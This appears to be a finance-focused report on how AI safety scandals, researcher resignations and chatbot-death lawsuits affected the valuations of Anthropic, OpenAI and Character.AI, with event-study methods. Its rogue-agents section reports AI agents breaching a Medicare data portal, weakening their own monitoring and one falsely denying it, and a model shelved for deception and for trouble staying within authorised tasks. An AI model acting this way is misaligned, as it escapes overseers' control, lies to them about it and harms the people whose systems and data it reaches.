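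On 6 September, two days before Coxon's posts, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave Anthropic a 60% chance of being worth at least $2tn at the end of its first day of trading, and an 88.5% chance of listing by the end of October, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Eleven days after the posts, the $2tn figure still appeared in the headline of The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic’s $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026). By 1 October the company was aiming to list before Thanksgiving, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'* (2026). It listed on 19 November at about $1.5tn.

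Anthropic therefore listed later and at a lower price than traders had expected just before Coxon resigned. It is hard to attribute much of this to him. *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026) described increasingly uncertain markets in early October, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that Anthropic's rapid growth had slowed in the third quarter. If the posts had frightened investors, the $2tn figure would probably have disappeared within days, although a newspaper headline is weak evidence of what fund managers thought.

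Anthropic also had enough cash that it didn't have to sell shares in the week of a scandal. Mowshowitz calculated that it still had $131bn of the $141bn it had raised. However, Anthropic had also committed itself to about $800bn of computing.

#### David Robinson

Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wants the rigour of a nuclear plant, and thinks OpenAI moves too quickly from launch to launch to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson argued that OpenAI's method of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI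 Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

OpenAI's next round, in autumn 2026, was the only one of the five cases in which investors openly resisted the price. Robinson's essay may have made them warier, but we can't separate its effect from that of the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra or the fall in technology shares.

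On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people followed his advice, investors would face a different problem from a single resignation, because a lab that lost most of the staff who test models and write safety reports before launches would have to delay its products or release them with less checking. Delays would lower expected profits, and weaker checks would raise the chance of an expensive failure.

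### What investors can learn from a resignation

A researcher who quits may know something that investors don't. How far this should lower the price depends on whether people resign more often from careless labs than from careful ones. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a lab has a serious hidden problem that would cut its value by a fifth. Suppose also that in any year there is a 30% chance of a public resignation at a lab with such a problem, and a 15% chance at a lab without one. After a resignation, the probability of a hidden problem is

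(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.15) ≈ 18%

The expected loss rises from 2% of the lab's value to 3.6%, so the price should fall by about 1.7%. For a company worth $965bn, that is $16bn, far too little to detect in a valuation that changes by half between rounds. If resignations were equally common at both kinds of lab, a resignation shouldn't change the price.

According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as a way to promote the company. But he had worked there for only four months, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He directed his warning about where the AI race would lead at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an investor choosing between them learned little from it.

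Investors also can't assume that former employees who stay silent are satisfied with a lab. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit papers let the company cancel the shares of former employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the month before because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company dropped the rule. Until then, investors had no way to tell whether former employees kept quiet because they were satisfied or because they wanted to keep their shares.

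On the first day of public trading in Anthropic's shares, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether the company's newly rich staff would leave. A researcher who can sell enough shares to retire gives up less by resigning than Coxon did, so investors may give less weight to the next warning.

Some resignations reflect a difference of values and reveal no hidden facts. Hitzig objected to advertising that OpenAI had already announced and that investors may have welcomed as a source of revenue. Leike's complaint that products came before safety could even reassure an investor who cares only about sales over the next few years. In such cases, the company's valuation might not fall even if every investor believed the person who left.

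Companies can also repeat a warning themselves, so that it is no longer news to investors. The day after Coxon's posts, Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, quoted the investor Azeem Azhar, who wrote that the risk of extinction "better appear" in Anthropic's IPO prospectus. The company did warn there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and also listed damage to the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger a good deal in the prospectus, but anyone who bought shares in November had notice of the risk that Coxon described.

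### Money that follows the person who leaves

A lab can also lose scarce expertise when a researcher resigns, and investors may then fund the person who left. In June 2024, Sutskever founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It planned to build only a safe superintelligent AI and to sell no products until it had done so. In September 2024 it raised $1bn at a valuation of $5bn, according to Reuters. It had about ten employees, so the valuation was roughly $500m per employee. In April 2025 it raised another $2bn at a reported valuation of $32bn.

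Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz already owned OpenAI shares when they became two of the first investors in Safe Superintelligence, so they were backing both Sutskever and the company he had left. During the board crisis, Sequoia was willing to support whatever Altman and Brockman did next, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investors Trying To Reinstate Sam Altman As CEO*. Sequoia seems to have cared more about staying close to the leading people than about which side they took on safety.

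During its October 2024 round, OpenAI asked investors not to fund five rivals, including Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic, Reuters reported, so it evidently saw them as a threat. But the $3bn that Sutskever raised in his first year was less than half of what OpenAI raised in that round. It's also unclear whether investors backed him for his caution or his record, since he had helped invent much of the technology behind modern AI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2bn at a $12bn valuation for her own lab, Thinking Machines, in 2025 without building her pitch around safety.

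Anthropic is the largest example. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* recounts that seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. They left partly because of disagreements over safety. By November 2026 investors valued Anthropic above OpenAI. The founders' departure hurt OpenAI far more than any bad publicity could have in 2021, because it created OpenAI's main competitor.

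### Departures of leading capability researchers

If investors care mainly about skill, a lab's value should fall more when it loses the people who make its models more capable than when it loses safety researchers. The best test came on 25 September 2024, a week before OpenAI's round closed, when Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and research vice-president Barret Zoph announced that they were leaving. Bloomberg had reported two weeks earlier that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $150bn before new money, and OpenAI got it. After the departures, OpenAI's finance chief wrote to investors that the round was oversubscribed, according to CNBC. With other buyers waiting, an investor who asked for a discount could easily have lost its place.

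OpenAI lost more researchers in the summer of 2025, when Meta hired several of them for a new AI laboratory. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100m. OpenAI's valuation still rose from $300bn in March to $500bn in October. The departures may have hurt OpenAI more through higher wages than through a lower valuation, because a lab that fears losing researchers has to pay those who stay more.

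There is no good evidence that losing capability researchers lowers a lab's valuation more than losing safety researchers does. The distinction is also hard to draw. Sutskever worked on both capabilities and safety, while Coxon trained new models and was not on a safety team, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Investors reacted strongly only in November 2023, when almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave at once.

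## Deaths linked to chatbots, agent incidents, and the finances of OpenAI and Character.AI

Families who link a death to a chatbot have sued two AI companies of very different size. Character.AI, a small company with one consumer product, has faced such lawsuits since 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. OpenAI has faced them since August 2025, and its valuation has risen from $300bn to $1.25tn.

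### Lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to fictional characters or create their own. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She argued that Character.AI had released a dangerous product to children without adequate protection. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, so investors could no longer assume that free-speech law would end such cases early.

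More families sued, including parents in Texas, Colorado and New York. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month.

Character.AI began restricting users under 18 in October 2025, and over several months it ended their access to open-ended chats. State attorneys general later put its audience at more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), while the company gave a figure of about 12 million in October 2026. The new age limits may explain part of the gap, as may different dates or ways of counting.

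### Google's deal with Character.AI

Character.AI raised $150m at a $1bn valuation in 2023, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7bn to license the company's technology, and hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 of its roughly 130 employees. The money bought out Character.AI's investors at a valuation of about $2.5bn.

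Google's deal came two months before Garcia sued. The 2023 investors had therefore more than doubled their money before the scandal became public, and the company had already lost its founders and many of its best researchers when the lawsuits began.

In October 2026 Disney offered $20m, mainly to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property. That is 2% of the company's 2023 valuation of $1bn. Google had already paid far more than $1bn for the people and technology that investors valued in 2023, so the difference shouldn't be attributed to the lawsuits.

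### What the bankruptcy filings show

*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a sworn declaration in which Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described the company's finances. The last two rows of this table are calculated from his figures, assuming that computing made up 45% of costs in August as well.

| August 2026 | $m |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 2.8 |
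| Advertising | 2.5 |
| Total revenue | 5.3 |
| Operating loss | 8 to 9 |
| Total costs | 13.3 to 14.3 |
| Computing | 6.0 to 6.4 |

Character.AI spent more on computing than it earned, so it would have lost money even if it had paid nothing to lawyers or staff. With 12 million monthly users, it earned about 44 cents per user per month and spent at least 50 cents on computing. Its average active user spent two hours a day on the service, which is attractive to advertisers but expensive to provide.

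Revenue grew throughout the scandal. Monthly subscription revenue rose from $0.6m in January 2024, the month before Setzer's death, to $2.8m. Advertising revenue, which the company introduced in mid-2025, grew from $0.5m a month that July to $2.5m. Some customers may have left because of the deaths or the age limits, but others more than replaced their spending.

Character.AI told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its failure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even without its legal problems. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasises high development costs and puts the company's debts at more than $50m. Ruwitch (2026) gave the lawsuits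 more prominence in *An AI chatbot files for bankruptcy*, citing legal challenges and the loss of top talent.

Adams also works for the company's proposed financial adviser, and his predecessor has left. He has little reason to defend old decisions, but he needs to attract bidders. A bidder can cut computing costs more easily than it can remove the risk of lawsuits over children, so he may have had some incentive to emphasise those costs.

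### Why investors didn't cover the losses

Character.AI needed $8m to $9m a month from investors, or roughly $100m a year, which is small by the industry's standards. According to Rijo's summary of the declaration, lawsuits and regulators "scared away investors". If so, the scandal did more damage by cutting off capital than by adding legal bills.

Legal claims can put off new investors because creditors and successful claimants get paid before shareholders. Suppose a company is worth $100m and needs another $100m. Without legal claims, the new investor would own half of a company worth $200m. If the company expects to pay $50m to claimants, it is worth only $150m after the investment, and the investor needs two-thirds of the shares to break even. If the claims could reach $200m, the investor's whole contribution might go to claimants, and many investors would refuse to invest.

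Character.AI's weak economics alone could have led investors to refuse, though. An investor who expected every new user to add to the losses would have stayed away even if the company had faced no lawsuits. Nobody has published the names of investors who turned Character.AI down, or their reasons, so it's unclear from the filings how much of the refusal was due to safety.

Safety also affects how much the creditors can recover. Disney's offer does not cover the app, which will close unless another buyer wants to run it, and the sale must be completed by 17 December. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. A buyer would have to pay for those changes.

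Character.AI may also sell data on 21 million users, including chat histories and locations, for $10m, according to Webrazzi's *İflas eden Character.AI, 21 milyon kullanıcının verilerini 10 milyon dolara satabilir* (2026). Attorneys general from 42 states object because the chats include sensitive conversations with children and about mental health. If the $10m would be in addition to Disney's $20m, blocking the data sale would cost creditors a third of the total proceeds.

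### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had rushed out the model he used. OpenAI denied responsibility but acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

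Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman, whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users are in distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users (about 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since people who are already unwell may turn to it for help.

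OpenAI added parental controls, began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer, and developed software to estimate whether a user is under 18. It reported that an update to its main model reduced unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65% to 80%. ChatGPT kept growing, from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026.

Investors' main concern is whether damages could become large relative to the company. Suppose, arbitrarily, that courts held OpenAI responsible for serious harm to one in a thousand of those 1.2 million people, at $5m per case. Damages would total $6bn, or about 0.5% of $1.25tn. A single $5m settlement would have equalled almost a month of Character.AI's revenue. A court order to redesign ChatGPT could cost OpenAI more than the damages.

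### OpenAI's valuations since 2025

OpenAI has sold shares, or arranged for its staff to sell them, four times since the start of 2025:

| Date | Type | Amount | Valuation | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Funding round | up to $40bn, in stages | $300bn, post-money | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | Tender offer | $6.6bn | $500bn | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price |
| February to March 2026 | Funding round | $122bn | $852bn, post-money | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
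| November 2026 | First part of a funding round | about $11bn | $1.25tn | Coatue, T. Rowe Price |

The tender offer is the best test of whether the Raine lawsuit affected OpenAI's valuation, because the press had reported the $500bn figure before the family sued. About a week after the lawsuit, OpenAI raised the maximum amount staff could sell to $10.3bn, and the valuation stayed at $500bn. Buyers who thought the lawsuit had damaged the company could have asked for a discount. Staff sold only $6.6bn, reportedly because employees preferred to keep their shares.

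The later lawsuits and OpenAI's own figures on user distress were public well before the February 2026 funding round, in which investors paid 46% more per share than buyers had in October. They might have paid even more without the lawsuits, but both the October and February investors chose to buy.

Reports disagree on whether OpenAI's proposed $1.25tn valuation in November includes the new money. AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026) treats the figure as excluding it, while *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the opposite. If the figure includes $20bn of new money, the share price has risen by 44% since March instead of 47%, which makes little difference here.

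### Rogue agents and a shelved model

In 2026 OpenAI had a different sort of scandal, involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the breach happened in June but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

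Four days after Fortune's count, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

The agent incidents may matter more to investors than the lawsuits. OpenAI now makes most of its money from business customers, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). A business that gives an agent access to its computer systems has reason to worry if that agent might hack a website or switch off its monitoring. Still, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that businesses supplied most of its sales, so they had not left in large numbers by then.

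OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had failed the company's alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception than before and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

The delay probably cost OpenAI little. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the shelved model would have added 5% to revenue for one month, its absence cost about $210m, less than 0.02% of OpenAI's valuation. The bigger risk is that stricter testing slows every future release and therefore OpenAI's growth. But some investors may have been glad that OpenAI tested the model properly and held it back.

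### Why investors resisted the autumn round

By early November OpenAI had received $11bn of the $30bn it sought in September at a valuation of $1.4tn. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), citing Bloomberg, named Coatue and T. Rowe Price as buyers in the first part, and SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz as other investors in the round. By 1 December the rest had not arrived.

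Safety news and financial news came almost together:

- September: OpenAI tells investors that its annualised revenue is $50bn, nearly $20bn less than it had told them a month earlier.
- 28 September: the press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 20 October: OpenAI describes the agents that weakened their monitoring.
- 22 October: American technology shares lose more than $1tn.
- 24 October: reports appear that OpenAI has cut its valuation target to $1.25tn.
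- 30 October: investors face a deadline to commit, and AI-related shares fall sharply again. Some investors reduce their commitments.
- 31 October: the press reports that OpenAI has cut the round to $20bn.

Based on the dates alone, either the agent incidents or the stock market could have caused the valuation cut. The reduced commitments fit the market explanation better, because they came on a day when AI shares were falling. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) linked the reduced commitments to the sell-off.

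Investors complained about OpenAI's opaque accounts and how fast it spends cash, according to a Financial Times report cited by Landymore. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5bn in its latest quarter. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from Anthropic's IPO, which gave people who wanted shares in an AI lab an alternative. None of the investors quoted mentioned the deaths, the agent incidents or the shelved model.

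The Financial Times had six sources on the fundraising, and some were blunt. One financial adviser said that not a single wealthy client was interested and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). People this willing to embarrass OpenAI would probably have mentioned safety if it had been a major concern, so their silence about it is some evidence that it wasn't. However, investors may find it easier to complain about accounts than about ethics, and those who refused on principle may never have entered the talks.

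The lower revenue figure is enough to explain the lower valuation. Revenue was more than a quarter below what investors had heard in August, but OpenAI cut its asking price by only 11%. Investors would have paid about 20 times revenue at a valuation of $1.4tn and revenue of nearly $70bn. They instead paid 25 times revenue, at $1.25tn and $50bn, so OpenAI's shares became more expensive relative to revenue during the worst of its safety news.

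Landymore says AI shares fell partly because investors feared new regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Publicised safety failures make regulation more likely, so OpenAI's rogue agents may have contributed to that fear. But Anthropic would have suffered the resulting loss too, so comparing the two labs would not reveal it.

### The postponed IPO

On 11 September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said it would be an "ill-advised moment", "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He wanted to work out what safety and alignment would require, and was happy to do so "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic three days earlier, and agents had recently hacked Hugging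 Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Altman gave safety as a reason for not raising money, which heads of labs rarely do. If he meant it, the scandals had a large effect that would not appear in any valuation, because they kept OpenAI out of the market where Anthropic raised more than $90bn two months later.

OpenAI already had other reasons to wait. In June The New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards an IPO in 2027. Ma says a top consideration then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its IPO and quickly fallen, and markets were also unsettled. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a $1tn valuation. An executive who has already decided to wait for a better price can cite safety with no downside, and has a reason to do so because it sounds better than a lack of buyers.

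Altman's explanation may still be partly true. He told Fortune that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest, such as pausing development. That is easier without a daily share price. On that explanation, OpenAI put off its IPO to have the freedom to act on safety, not because investors had demanded a discount for scandals.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the new date for OpenAI's IPO. The company sought private funding in October and November, which sources described to the press as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. If its quarterly operating loss were entirely cash, $20bn would cover about four and a half months of losses.

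### Small company, large company

Character.AI suffered far more than OpenAI, and studies of listed companies also find that small firms lose more after AI failures. Character.AI lost between $1.50 and $1.70 for each dollar of revenue in August. OpenAI lost about $1.10 per dollar in its latest quarter, if its revenue ran at $50bn a year. Both companies depended on outside funding to cover their losses, but only OpenAI could still raise it.

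Legal claims explain part of this. A $50m bill would roughly double Character.AI's known debts, but it is 0.004% of OpenAI's valuation. Legal fees are also a larger burden for a small company, because defending a difficult case costs it about as much as it costs a large one. OpenAI can also pay for damages that insurers refuse to cover.

The two companies also had different customers. Character.AI sold companionship and entertainment to consumers, many of them young. When it barred children from open-ended chats, it gave up part of its only market. OpenAI could restrict ChatGPT for teenagers while still selling coding tools to businesses, whose managers had little reason to cancel because of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

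But the two companies also differed in ways unrelated to safety. Google had hired away Character.AI's founders in 2024, and they were the main reason to believe that the company would build better models than its rivals. Disney had demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters without permission. OpenAI kept Altman, built its own leading models and had suppliers such as Nvidia that profited from its growth. A company with Character.AI's costs might well have failed after losing its founders, even without any lawsuits.

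OpenAI's size protects it only as long as investors believe in its growth. Its legal risks look small beside its $1.25tn valuation, but it would have to pay damages in cash. It is losing cash quickly, and investors were less willing to supply it in November than in March.

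## What share prices do after AI failures at listed companies

Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded, and some of their AI failures have a clear date, so researchers can use event studies to check whether their share prices fell afterward. This isn't possible for the lawsuits families filed against OpenAI and Character.AI, because neither company had a daily share price at the time.

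### How an event study works

An event study has four steps:

1. Estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The researcher takes a period before the event and fits the line R = a + b × M, where R is the share's return on a given day, M is the market's return, and a and b are constants. If b is 1.5, the share typically falls 1.5% when the market falls 1%. *ESG Reputation Risk Matters* (2023) uses 120 trading days ending two days before the news, with the S&P 500 index as the market. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, uses a year.
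2. Predict the share's return for each day around the event, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return, R − (a + b × M).
3. Add up the abnormal returns over a short window, often from the day before the news to the day after. The extra days allow for leaks and for investors who react slowly.
4. Test the sum against zero. The test starts from the assumption that the event had no effect, as *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) sets out. If the sum is more than about 1.96 times its normal variation, chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, and researchers call it statistically significant.

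Suppose a is zero, b is 1.2 and the share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%. Over three days the share falls by 1%, 6% and 1%, while the market is flat, falls 2% and then rises 0.5%. The model predicts returns of 0, −2.4% and +0.6%, which leaves abnormal returns of −1%, −3.6% and −1.6%, or −6.2% in total. The standard deviation over three days is 2% × √3, or about 3.5%. The abnormal loss is 1.8 times that, so it is not significant, even though the share fell by 8%.

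The method measures only the response to news. It misses any discount that investors had already applied for AI risk, and it gives the wrong answer if the news also moves the market index. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) uses the example of Intel. In July 2020, Intel announced a long delay to its next chips. Its shares fell sharply, and those of its rival AMD rose. AMD's gain would have raised an index that included it, making Intel's abnormal loss look larger than it was.

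A scandal that frightens investors away from AI in general would cause the opposite error. Suppose it lowers a lab's shares by 5% and the index by 1%, and b is 1.5. The model subtracts 1.5 points as the market's effect and gives a loss of only 3.5%. The problem is serious for AI companies because news from one can affect many others. In February 2026, for example, shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic released a tool for legal work. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving affected companies out of the index, or looking at prices within the day.

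### Amazon's biased hiring tool

Amazon's shares in October 2018 show why it matters to adjust for movements in the wider market. Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped an experimental AI recruiting tool because it was biased against women. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) dates the story to 9 October. Narayanan's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2025), links the news to an 8.1% fall in Amazon's share price, from $93.52 that day to $85.97 on 11 October.

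But the S&P 500 also fell, by 3.3% on 10 October and 2.1% on 11 October, as investors worried about rising interest rates. If Amazon's b was 1.5, a plausible value for a fast-growing technology company, the model predicts a fall of about 8% over the two days, which would account for almost all of Amazon's fall without the hiring tool.

With a b of 1, an abnormal loss of about 2.8% would remain. If Amazon's abnormal returns typically varied by 2% a day, they would vary by about 2.8% over two days, so a loss of that size would be normal. The news itself is also unlikely to explain the whole 8% fall. Amazon was worth about $900bn, so it lost more than $70bn in two days, far more than an abandoned internal experiment was likely to cost it.

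### Three studies of AI failures

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that, on average, these failures lowered the company's value. Share prices fell more at small firms than at large ones. Recent failures led to larger losses than older ones, and accuracy failures led to the largest losses, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

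The result for small firms fits the contrast between Character.AI and OpenAI, since the same bill is a larger share of a small company's value. The growing share-price losses in recent years may matter more to the labs. Companies' profits depend more on AI than they used to, so investors can now learn more about future profits from a failure. If that explains the growing losses, an AI lab should be more exposed than a company for which AI is a sideline.

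The ranking by type is less certain. If the 120 failures were spread evenly, each type would have 30. If abnormal returns over the window had a standard deviation of 4%, the average for one type would have a standard error, or typical sampling error, of 4%/√30 = 0.7%, and the difference between two types would have a standard error of about 1%. Two types would then have to differ by about two percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Types ranked next to each other, such as safety and privacy, could easily swap places in another sample.

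*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger loss, averaging 21.04% in the short term for five American financial firms after AI incidents. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. Firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flows than firms without them.

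Five firms are too few to generalise from. If four of them had lost 5% and the fifth 85%, the average would still have been 21%. The average loss is also suspiciously large, at two-thirds of the 31.5% that Union Carbide lost after the 1984 gas leak at its plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 3,000 people immediately. A more likely explanation is that some of these firms were already in trouble. A weak bank may be more likely to run AI carelessly, and its shares may also fall further on any bad news. The figures for bankruptcy risk and cash flow fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that the incidents caused the harm.

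In *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (2026), Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues cite this result in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and company filings. Presumably, investors who read the warning had already lowered the price. If so, Anthropic's IPO price may already reflect some of the cost of a scandal, because its prospectus warned of catastrophic risks.

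Disclosure may also simply indicate that a company is large. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of listed companies and found that eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, accounted for 87% of the incidents whose risk had been disclosed. Share prices of large companies fall less after an AI failure, according to Song and colleagues. If a few large companies also dominate the sample that Jiang and colleagues used, they need to compare companies of the same size before attributing the smaller fall to the warning.

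Most warnings are also too vague for investors to learn much from. When a company had disclosed a risk before an incident and kept it in its next filing, it left the wording unchanged in 45% of cases and made only general edits in another 44%. A vague warning could still limit the fall in share price, because shareholders may find it harder to sue a company for hiding a risk it had listed.

AI labs are largely missing from this kind of research. Allmendinger and colleagues had to leave out private companies, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

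### Alphabet after errors by Bard and Gemini

The two best-known share-price falls after AI errors were both at Alphabet. In February 2023, Google published an advertisement for Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, in which the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% on 8 February, cutting the company's value by about $100bn.

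The S&P 500 fell only 1.1% that day, so the market explains little of the loss. Competition may explain much more, since Microsoft had presented a new version of the Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, the day before. Google held its own presentation in Paris on 8 February, and many viewers found it disappointing. Investors would have had good reason to worry about Google's search business even if Bard had answered the astronomy question correctly, and the mistake may have mattered mainly as a sign that Google was behind.

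A year later, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War. Google stopped it from generating images of people on 22 February 2024. Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% on 26 February, two trading days later, wiping roughly $80bn off its market value. The pictures were no longer news by then, but investors may have needed the weekend to conclude that the problem went beyond one feature. An event study with a three-day window centred on the pause would have missed the fall.

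Neither loss lasted. By mid-May 2023 Alphabet's shares were above their price before the Bard error, and they ended the year about 30% above it. They took about three weeks to recover from the Gemini fall, helped by a report that Apple might use Gemini in the iPhone. Alphabet beat the S&P 500 over both periods, so a rising market was not the only reason for the recoveries. Investors may have overreacted at first, or later good news may have outweighed a real loss.

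People also remember these two cases because the shares fell. In May 2024 Google's AI search summaries advised users to put glue on pizza, and the widespread mockery caused no comparable fall. A fair estimate of how AI failures affect share prices has to include errors like that one.

### Cyberattacks and other corporate misconduct

Studies of other kinds of failure have much larger samples and give an idea of what to expect. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) covers 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct at 2,309 US-listed companies between 2007 and 2020. Share prices fell by 0.08% to 0.12%, and companies lost up to $89.78m in market value. A company worth $1.5tn would lose $1.2bn to $1.8bn at the same percentages.

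That average covers many minor stories. Investors reacted more strongly when the incident was severe, when an influential outlet reported it, or when it concerned something likely to affect the company's finances. News about environmental harm had a significant effect only if the incident was severe, so publicity alone doesn't explain the losses. A scandal like Grok's sexualised images, which was both severe and widely reported, should cause a larger loss than the average, though how much larger is unclear.

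Cyberattacks are a closer comparison, because they also raise doubts about how carefully a company runs its technology. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 attacks on US-listed companies from 2012 to 2022. The average company lost $309.33m on the day of the news and $618.65m over three days.

First-time victims lost more than companies that had been attacked before. If AI scandals work the same way, Grok's sexualised images would have surprised investors less than its antisemitic posts, because the posts had already shown that xAI's safeguards were weak. Losses were also larger at companies with stronger data-privacy systems, perhaps because investors had expected more of them. By analogy, Anthropic might lose more than xAI from an identical failure, since Anthropic presents itself as the careful lab.

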